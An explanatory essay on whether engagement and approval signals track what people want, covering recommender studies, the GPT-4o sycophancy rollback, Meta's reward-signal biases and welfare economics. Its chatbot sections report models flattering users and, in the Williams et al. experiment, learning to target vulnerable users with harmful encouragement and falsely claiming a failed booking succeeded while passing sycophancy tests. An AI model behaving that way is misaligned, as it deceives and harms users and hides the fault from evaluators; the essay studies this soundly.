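A user who understands the problem could try to train the algorithm by refusing recommendations that tempt them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort. In this model, the algorithm does aim for engagement. System 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, and system 1 determines how long the user stays with it.

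One of Shirali's examples is a person who plays music while working. They want calm music but are also a fan of a singer whose songs are gripping and distracting. Suppose they listen to ten songs in a row whenever they accept the singer and four whenever they accept calm music. An algorithm that maximises listening will keep offering the singer unless the person accepts less than 40% of the time, since 40% of ten songs is four.

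Shirali treats this as a game in which users move first. Each type of user commits to a policy, such as always refusing the singer. The algorithm has learned these policies from past data and uses each acceptance or refusal to update its estimate of the user's type. What it offers one user therefore depends partly on what others want. If enough listeners want calm music, the algorithm offers it from the start. If most want the singer, the person at work has to refuse the singer to show that they are different.

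A person who refuses a recommendation gives up something now to get something better later. Suppose calm music is worth 10 each time and the singer 8, and let γ be the weight the person gives to the next recommendation relative to the current one. Accepting the singer every time is worth 8 + 8γ + 8γ² + …, which equals 8/(1 − γ). Getting nothing once by refusing, then calm music every time after, is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8.

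Shirali converts γ into a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which at 0.8 is five recommendations. In general, refusing is worthwhile only if the person's horizon is longer than

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

where r is the value of each kind of music to the person. Shirali calls this minimum the burden of alignment. People with shorter horizons accept the singer every time, so they end up serving the algorithm's goal even though they moved first. If the singer were worth 9.5, the burden would rise to twenty recommendations, although giving in would then cost the person only 0.5 each time.

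An easy way to signal dislike reduces the burden. Suppose the app adds a "not interested" button that takes 0.2 in effort to press. The person can now press the button and still accept the singer just under 40% of the time, which is worth about 0.4 × 8 − 0.2 = 3, whereas a plain refusal is worth nothing. The burden falls from five recommendations to 3.5.

These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that users know what everything is worth to them and that the algorithm has access to every user type's policy. Shirali applies the same reasoning to a chatbot that charges for each use, where a student may benefit from a long conversation but an engineer wants a quick answer. If the chatbot's default suits the student, the burden falls on the engineer.

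A way to state preferences is easy to use only if people remember that it exists. *Compass* (2026) tested prompts inside a social media feed that invited people to reflect on what they wanted to see. People in the comparison group had to leave the feed to change their preferences, and one of them forgot the system existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". The prompts made preferences easier to express, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how long they watched content they had asked to avoid.

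### Do people scroll more than they want to?

Research by Reinecke and Hofmann, described in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), found that more than half of social media sessions conflict with another important goal. A conflict doesn't show that the person chose wrongly, because the other goal may have been able to wait. *Before You Scroll Again* treats self-control as a single calculation rather than a contest between two systems. In the moment, a person weighs reward, effort and what they are giving up, and distant goals are often outweighed.

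Stronger evidence of overuse comes from letting people limit their own use. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. They recruited people through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phone use. Everyone installed an app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen 60% could also use the app to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day. Most of this group couldn't override their limits immediately.

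Setting limits was voluntary and unpaid, but 78% of the people who could set them chose limits that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. People who could set limits used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less, or 16% less, than people who couldn't. When Allcott and colleagues offered people money to give up the feature for three weeks, they valued it at $4.20 on average. Someone whose choices always matched their plans would have no reason to turn down money to keep the feature. However, the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the feature would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

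They also tested for habits, which Kleinberg and colleagues leave out of their model. For three weeks, a random quarter of participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps, and they used them 56 minutes a day less. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using an app today therefore seems to increase how much a person wants to use it later.

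When they account for habits, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. This is more than twice the 22 minutes because using the apps less also weakens the habit. The higher estimate depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade, as well as on the comparison between groups that directly produced the 22 minutes.

People seem to foresee most of their overuse. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, participants who received neither payments nor limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though they had just been told their recent average and were rewarded for accurate predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues, who model a person who foresees the overuse perfectly, therefore overstate people's foresight only slightly on average.

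A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), attributes less than 10 minutes of app use a day to self-control problems for 22% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The average loss is small, at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. Scaled up to all American users, that is about $20 billion a year, while estimates of a single platform's value to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Most people are probably in the middle rows of the table above, getting less from these apps than they could but still better off with them than without.

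Cutting back modestly improved well-being. The payments raised a survey measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Happiness and anxiety did not change significantly. The limits raised the measure by 0.04 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using an app more than you would have chosen in advance. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they judge a person's use by the earlier plan, not the choice made in the moment. Someone who planned to spend thirty minutes on an app but stayed for fifty because an old friend got in touch would count as having overused it, even if they were glad they stayed.

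The brief uses the same standard to separate addictive features from engaging ones. A feature is addictive if people choosing in advance would rather do without it, and engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. In the two-system model, the addictive feature raises p and the engaging one raises v or q. Both increase time on the app, so they are hard to tell apart in court. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, in the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial.

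### Do people want the posts that engagement selects?

Time limits show that people want less of something, but not which posts they would rather see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users about individual tweets in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

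Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking selected, by 0.06 standard deviations. That is a small benefit from a system that made people spend more time on the platform in Twitter's own experiments, but it doesn't suggest that engagement generally conflicts with what people say they want. However, people rated the political tweets that the ranking selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The selected political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

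Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by taking the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement feed. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had selected, so a real platform with more tweets to choose from might do better. Rating a tweet just after reading it is also a momentary choice, and people who want to see their opponents insulted may or may not endorse that desire on reflection.

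Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared people's feeds with their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, which are less fleeting than momentary choices. In the autumn of 2024, they asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about these values. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts these people followed, and checked which posts the algorithm promoted.

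The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with people's own (−0.15). This mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but what they replied to had almost no relation to their values, and for Democrats the relation was slightly negative. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If someone replies to a post to object to it, the algorithm may show them more posts like it. The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people,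 and nobody has tested the explanation by changing the weights. If it is right, impulse isn't the only source of the problem, because a person can stand by a considered reply the next day and still not want another post like the one that provoked it.

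## What happens when chatbots are trained on immediate approval?

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained a new version of ChatGPT, and it withdrew that version within days. A developer might hope to avoid the problems with engagement by training on such ratings, because a thumbs-up at least signals approval, while a reply to a post on X may be an objection.

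### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

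OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Which answers the training favors depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose a flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on predicted thumbs-up, while a candid answer scores 8 and 5. If thumbs-up gets 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6, but if it gets half the weight, the flattering answer does, 7.5 to 6.5.

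OpenAI thinks something like this happened. The update combined the new ratings signal with changes to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the shift larger. But because OpenAI changed several things at once and called this an early assessment, we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

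The tests before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's written policy for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no test required for release measured it. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But that test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to win momentary approval was likely to do well on it.

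Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone, although they hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers than to the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

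OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities. A few days later, it said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates early.

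OpenAI planned to keep using the ratings, but in a different way. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Four biases in Meta's user signals

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of what can go wrong. It describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, which it measured by how regularly people used the characters and, among those who did, how much they used them. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions for a week each. The paper reports that seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8% for regularity and 19.4% for amount.

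Annotators' comparisons provided the main reward. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict how real users would react, for example whether they would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes. Those two predictions largely agreed with the annotators about which versions were better, so they looked like a cheap extra source of reward. But the team found four biases that made them unsuitable as a direct target for training:

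- Users often don't rate a clarifying question and save their thumbs-up for the final answer. A model trained on predicted thumbs-up will therefore prefer a long answer to a question, even when it needs more information.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people are thanking each other and saying good night. The prediction model learns to associate approval with pleasantries and flattery.
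- The balance of positive and negative ratings depends on what people are doing, and differs between romantic role-play and making images, for instance. The prediction model can score well by recognising the activity, without learning which of two replies is better.
- Someone who was already happy with the conversation is more likely to approve of the next reply. The prediction model gives too much weight to that earlier mood and too little to the reply itself.

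These patterns can help a model predict ratings. They become a problem when a developer trains a chatbot to raise the predicted rating, because the chatbot can then produce the pleasantries without the good conversation that usually comes before them. The bias against clarifying questions would also affect the student who asks for a full solution late at night. An assistant that asks what the student has tried may get no rating for the question, even if asking helps the student work better that evening.

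Training pushed a learned score too far in the twelfth version. One reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with a typical 50% to 65% for successful versions. Yet real users chatted about as regularly as before, and those who chatted did so 2.9% less. The main reward came from annotators' preferences, not thumbs-up ratings, so this failure shows the risk of optimising any learned score too hard.

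After this, Nie and colleagues used the predicted reactions only to help rank candidate replies. The model writes several replies to a message and trains on the top-ranked one if it scores well enough. This limits the damage because the model trains only on replies it already produces. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model keeps moving towards whatever scores higher, including strange replies that exploit a flaw in the score. Ranking isn't completely safe, since a developer who picked the most flattering candidate in every round would end up with a more flattering model.

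A better reward signal may not remove every bias either. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, but the chatbot's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages.

Nie and colleagues don't report whether chatting more made people better off. As in the two-system model of scrolling, higher engagement could mean that the characters were better company or that people found it harder to stop.

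### What simulated users can teach a model

An earlier experiment with simulated users suggests that training on approval can produce much worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from other language models playing users. The model learned to encourage harmful plans, agree with extreme political views and tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

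In one setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests, so adding such tests to a release process may not be enough to catch the problem. Further safety training and filtering helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

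Williams and colleagues designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how many real people would. The false booking is more worrying because it doesn't require an unusually vulnerable user. Most people would approve of an assistant that said it had booked their flight, until they found out it hadn't. Collecting ratings after people know the outcome would avoid this particular error.

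### Do people prefer the help that works?

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer what helps them by measuring preference and helpfulness separately. On a website called Planorama, 126 people answered 300 maths and trivia questions. Language models had written two step-by-step plans for each question. People first said which plan they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly. They then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to answer, using a calculator or web search. This gave 5,584 comparisons of plans and 4,388 attempts to follow one.

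Balepur and colleagues combined accuracy and speed into one score for each plan, adjusted for its users' skill. The plan most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, counting ties as half. Picking at random would give 50%.

One question was about a basketball player who scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each game. People had to find how many three-pointers she averaged. One plan worked with totals for all 15 games:

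345 − 60 − 150 = 135 points, then 135 / 3 / 15 = 3

The other started with her points per game:

345 / 15 = 23, then 23 − 4 − 10 = 9, and 9 / 3 = 3

Most people preferred the plan with totals, but only 30% of those who used it got the answer right on their first try, compared with 100% of those who used the per-game plan.

The overall result is less striking than it looks. Plans averaged only about seven attempts each, so luck must have decided which plan counted as more helpful in many pairs. That would pull the agreement towards 50% even if people were good judges. The margin of error is also about 8 percentage points either way, with 150 questions of each kind.

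Balepur and colleagues also assigned plans at random, which allows a comparison that doesn't depend on those labels. People who got the plan they wanted rarely differed in accuracy or speed from those who got the other one. This could be because people can't tell which plan will help, or because the two plans were usually about equally good. The study did find a gap between the better and worse plan in each pair, but it sorted the plans by their results, which would create a gap even between identical plans.

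People also judged the plans before trying them, whereas users usually give a thumbs-up after reading an answer and sometimes after using it. Planorama is therefore most relevant to annotators' comparisons, since annotators often judge help they never have to use. Six existing reward models matched people's preferences on 53% to 67% of the questions, but picked the more helpful plan on only 51% to 60%.

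### When a chatbot takes the user's side

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels, where it is harder to measure whether an answer helps than it is with a maths problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. On general questions, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

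The study's headline figure is that AI affirms people's actions 49% more often than humans do. According to Stanford University (2026), this covers both the general questions and the forum posts. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the forum posts was zero and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero. If so, the models affirmed the user's actions on about 87% of the general questions.

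Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute in which the forum had sided against them, and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one designed not to be.

| Measure, sycophantic replies compared with the others | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
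|---|---|---|
| How far people felt they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted them more and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. Changing the tone from warm to neutral, or telling people that the reply came from a person, made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer therefore can't expect to solve the problem by making the chatbot sound less friendly.

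It is hard to say how much of this was a mistake. The forum provides an independent verdict on the imagined disputes, but someone who left a chat about a real conflict feeling more in the right may have been right. The experiments also compared two kinds of reply, so the critical replies may have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they went on to apologise.

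An apology may also help the other person more than the user. The experiments are therefore better evidence that users can approve of responses that harm other people than that they approve of responses they wouldn't want on reflection.

### Signals that disagree with one another

Collecting several momentary signals may not be safer than relying on one, because a change to a chatbot can affect one signal and leave another untouched. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found such a case on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models. Visitors see the answers side by side and can ask a follow-up question or vote for one of the models.

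Slow answers are often long or respond to hard questions, so comparing them directly with fast ones would be misleading. Chen and colleagues instead relied on delays that occurred because the companies running the models were busier on some days, which was unrelated to the answers' content. Across 324,029 conversations, a slower first exchange made visitors less likely to ask a second question. Among the conversations with a decisive vote, slower answers did not detectably win more or fewer votes.

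The website also produced the opposite pattern by accident. To save money, it randomly reused stored answers for some repeated questions. A stored answer appeared in full within a fraction of a second, while a new one appeared gradually as the model wrote it. The 265 texts that visitors saw both ways won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Visitors also called them superficial or incorrect more often when they appeared at once.

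| Change in delivery | Effect on votes | Effect on follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| The answer takes twice as long to write | No detectable change | 1.3 percentage points fewer, from 23% |
| A stored answer appears at once | 25.8 percentage points less likely to win | No detectable change |

A vote compares two answers, so it can't measure the harm from a delay that affects both. Most of that harm came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, the median wait was 111 seconds.

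The two rows of the table cover different kinds of conversations. Stored answers mostly went to short, common questions, such as the capital of France, and visitors asked a follow-up in only about 9% of those conversations. A small effect on follow-ups could have gone unnoticed.

Votes alone would give a developer no reason to shorten long waits, and follow-up questions alone would give no reason to change how stored answers appear. Neither signal shows whether the visitor benefited. Someone may stop asking questions because the answer was complete, or keep asking because it was confusing.

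### Two weeks without an assistant

People's reactions to single replies don't reveal all of an assistant's effects. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants. A randomly chosen group stopped for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty assistants. Of the participants, 84.4% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

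Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. For someone of average loneliness, that is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 46th. People in this group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Their daily working hours did not change significantly. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the group said they had turned to other people for something they would normally have asked an AI.

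For example, someone who wants a recipe can ask ChatGPT or phone their sister. If they ask ChatGPT, the recipe may be excellent and deserve its thumbs-up, but they miss out on talking to their sister. Even a carefully considered rating of the recipe could not record that loss.

The trial has several weaknesses:

- The researchers accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend on an assistant more, or value it more, may react differently.
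- More people dropped out of the one-day group. In that group 74.3% completed the final survey, compared with 85.9% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues report similar results after adjusting for this, but the adjustment can only use what they knew about the people who left.
- Only 81.4% of those who finished in the two-week group fully avoided assistants, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller.
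- Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so their expectations may have influenced their answers.

The benefits were also narrow. People's mood and broader well-being didn't change significantly, and 42.3% of the two-week group's comments described little or no change in their social lives. The reduction in loneliness didn't depend on how much time people had spent with AI each day, though it was larger for people with older accounts. If assistants simply took up time people would otherwise spend with others, we would expect heavier daily users to benefit more from stopping.

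In a follow-up two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, which they hadn't at the end of the trial. Only 442 people answered this survey, so these results are less certain. If they are right, even a two-week trial can end too early to show some effects.

### When approval is a good guide

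Approval works better when people can see what is wrong with an answer. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, annotators marked replies that broke a character's instructions and rewrote them where necessary. The share of replies that broke instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth versions, and unnecessary refusals in real users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5% across all 15 versions. Readers can usually spot both faults straight away.

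Even a preference for something superficial, such as brevity, can favour the more helpful response. In Planorama, people preferred shorter plans for both trivia and maths questions. Shorter plans helped them more with trivia, but length made no detectable difference to how well they did at maths. For a joke or a bedtime story, enjoyment may be most of the benefit.

Learning is hard to judge in the moment. A student who reads a clear solution may feel that they understand the method, then find a week later that they can't use it without help. Asking "How much did you learn?" instead of "Did you like this answer?" still collects an opinion from someone who hasn't yet tried to use the method. A later test without the assistant would be better evidence.

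But a test score wouldn't show what the student wants either. They might learn more from an hour of hints and still prefer, after thinking it over, to spend the hour on something else. Someone who felt a little less lonely without ChatGPT might decide that its help with their work mattered more.

The deactivation trial gives mixed evidence about what its participants would choose. Two weeks after it ended, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the change in use did not differ significantly between the groups. To find out what people endorse, researchers would have to show them how each arrangement affected them and then ask which one they want to keep.

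## Is there a true preference beneath inconsistent choices?

Even people who have seen how each arrangement affects them may answer differently from one day to the next. Someone might want ChatGPT back when a report is due but be glad to do without it at dinner with friends. Economists and philosophers have long argued over whether one of two such answers reflects the person's true preference, often using the example of choosing dessert in a cafeteria.

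### The case for trusting choices

Economists usually judge welfare by revealed preferences, which means option x counts as better for a person than option y if the person picks x when both are on offer. This approach relies on choices, which anyone can observe and which are harder to fake than words. Anybody can claim to love opera, but a person who buys a ticket gives up money and an evening. The approach also lets economists avoid deciding whether opera is good for people.

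Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives three possible reasons for deferring to people's choices. Choices may be a good proxy for well-being, a general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government, or they may deserve respect in themselves. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, adds that someone can defer to people out of respect for their autonomy, or out of humility about what is good for others, while accepting that people sometimes choose badly.

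The definition above depends on people's choices agreeing with one another. Suppose Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. By that definition, cake is both better and worse for him than fruit. The owners who wanted $7.12 for a mug that others valued at $3.12 raise the same difficulty. Being handed a mug seems a poor reason to double its value, but Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

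Even consistent choices may not show which outcome leaves a person better off. Bernheim imagines a man who can share money equally with a partner or keep it all. He always shares, but only to avoid feeling guilty, and he would be happier if someone else imposed the unequal split. An observer can't discover this by letting him hand the decision to someone else, because he would feel guilty about that too.

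### Removing the errors

Many behavioural economists treat some choices as mistakes. They try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and measure the person's welfare by those preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification.

Its best-known version comes from *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They ask how a cafeteria director should arrange the food when customers tend to take whatever is most prominent. She can't give customers what they would choose on their own, because that depends on how she arranges the counter. Thaler and Sunstein want her to make customers better off "as judged by themselves", by which they mean the judgments people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

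This standard helps the director only if the display doesn't change those judgments too. Robert Sugden, an economist and one of the main critics of purification, made a similar point in a reply to Sunstein, which Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*. In his example, a patient agrees to an operation after a doctor draws his attention to its benefits. Shortly before surgery, the patient reads a website that presents the same facts the opposite way and wishes he had refused. He approved of the nudge only while he saw things as the doctor did.

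Other economists have tried to calculate the error-free preference. Infante and colleagues discuss a method that Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001 for a doctor whose patient is unconscious. The doctor has a survey in which the patient chose between hypothetical treatments, but the answers conflict. The doctor uses the answers to estimate how much the patient misjudges probabilities and how much extra weight the patient gives to losses, then works out what the patient would have chosen without these tendencies.

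Suppose the survey suggests that the patient counts losses double, and an operation has an even chance of improving the patient's health by 8 units or worsening it by 5. With the extra weight, the operation is worth

0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 × 5 = −1

so the patient would refuse it. Without the extra weight, it is worth

0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 5 = 1.5

so the doctor operates. The decision depends entirely on whether the extra weight is an error. A patient who dreads getting worse, and could explain why, would receive an operation they didn't want.

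Even when two choices clearly conflict, it can be unclear which one to correct. The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous example, which the statistician Leonard Savage rewrote as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
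| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 but Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Within each pair, the last 89 tickets pay the same whichever gamble a person picks. On the first 11 tickets, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 the same as Gamble 4. According to expected utility theory, someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should therefore also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Savage himself had chosen Gambles 1 and 4, and after writing out the tickets he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But he would have been just as consistent if he had kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

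### Better-informed desires and desires about desires

Philosophers have similar ideas about which of a person's wants should count. Informed-desire theories, for example, define what is good for a person by the preferences they would have if they knew the facts and thought clearly.

The standard objection is that so much information could give the person different needs. Thoma imagines that if she knew everything anyone has published, she would no longer want to read or learn. That would be a bad reason for her to stop reading now. The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this case by asking what the informed person would want their actual, less informed self to want. An informed adviser could see that the actual person still has plenty to learn. But the adviser may have become so different from the actual person that it is unclear why that person should accept the advice. The philosopher Connie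 Rosati developed this objection in the 1990s.

Harry Frankfurt looked instead at second-order desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want to smoke. In a 1971 essay on free will, he argued that an addict who doesn't want his craving to govern what he does has sided with his desire to abstain, which makes that desire more truly his own. If this were a general test, Joe's true preference would be for fruit if he wished he didn't want cake.

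Gary Watson, another philosopher, objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just one more desire. If it needs support from a third desire, the third will need support from a fourth. Second-order desires also don't always deserve more trust than the desires they are about. Someone who has learned to be ashamed of an innocent pleasure may wish they didn't enjoy it, but they may be better off without the shame.

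The same regress appears when economists ask people to rule on their own conflicting choices. Suppose Joe orders fruit in the morning for lunch the next day, but would pick cake if he waited until lunch. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, consider letting him decide which choice should stand. He has to decide in the morning or earlier, when he is still at a distance from the cake. This is the same kind of choice as the morning order, so it isn't a neutral way to settle the conflict.

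### Ranking only what people never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel's own proposal drops the search for a true preference and uses only the part of a person's choices that doesn't conflict. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options and d is a condition such as the layout of a counter, the time of the decision or the default. The condition may affect what the person chooses, but whoever is judging the person's welfare treats it as irrelevant. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation. Then x is better than y, written x P* y, if

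for every situation (X, d) that counts and offers both x and y, y is not in C(X, d)

In other words, the person never chooses y when x is available.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding what belongs in d by considering what would change if somebody else made the choice. A red car is still red if a friend picks it, so colour is part of the option. But a friend can't choose "fruit that Joe chose in the morning", so the time of Joe's decision belongs in d.

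The words "that counts" allow the economist to exclude situations in which the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. An economist might also exclude a situation because the person failed a simple test of whether they understood the options, or because a brain scan showed that they couldn't have taken in the information.

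Suppose the cafeteria sells fruit, yoghurt, fresh cake and yesterday's cake, all at the same price. Joe takes whatever is nearest the front, except that he avoids yesterday's cake if there is anything else. One day, the staff swap the labels on the two cakes, so he mistakes the old one for the fresh one.

| Situation | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit at the front | Fruit | Yoghurt | Fresh cake | Yesterday's cake |
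| Cake at the front | Fresh cake | Yoghurt | Fruit | Yesterday's cake |
| Cake at the front, labels swapped | Yesterday's cake | Yoghurt | Fruit | Fresh cake |

Four desserts make six pairs. If all three situations count, Joe reverses himself on every pair, so no pair has a ranking. Without the day of the swapped labels, three pairs have a ranking, because fruit, yoghurt and fresh cake are each better than yesterday's cake. The other three pairs remain unranked, so the director learns that she should throw out the old cake, but not how to arrange the counter. If she sold ten fresh desserts and Joe kept the same habit, reversing the display would leave all 45 pairs of fresh desserts unranked.

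The criterion avoids one serious problem, because its rankings can't form a circle. Suppose x were better than y, y better than z and z better than x. A person offered all three would have to choose one, but a better one would always be available, and by definition they never choose an option when a better one is available. The argument works only if the situations that count include one offering all three options, which Bernheim and Rangel assume.

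Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion can rank more pairs without overruling a choice that counts. Anyone who wants to rank fruit above cake for Joe therefore has to reject some of his choices, and needs a reason for rejecting those and not the others. They accept the ambiguity this leaves. For instance, someone might choose strawberry jam over any single alternative but buy nothing when offered thirty flavours. On their view, either the jam or nothing could defensibly be called best for this person when all thirty are on offer.

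### An inner rational agent?

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as if a perfectly rational agent were trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has coherent preferences, but the shell, made up of inattention, weak will and poor memory, stops the person from acting on them. Though they don't suggest that any economist literally believes this, they object that purification makes sense only if people could form coherent preferences without these errors, and that nobody has explained how.

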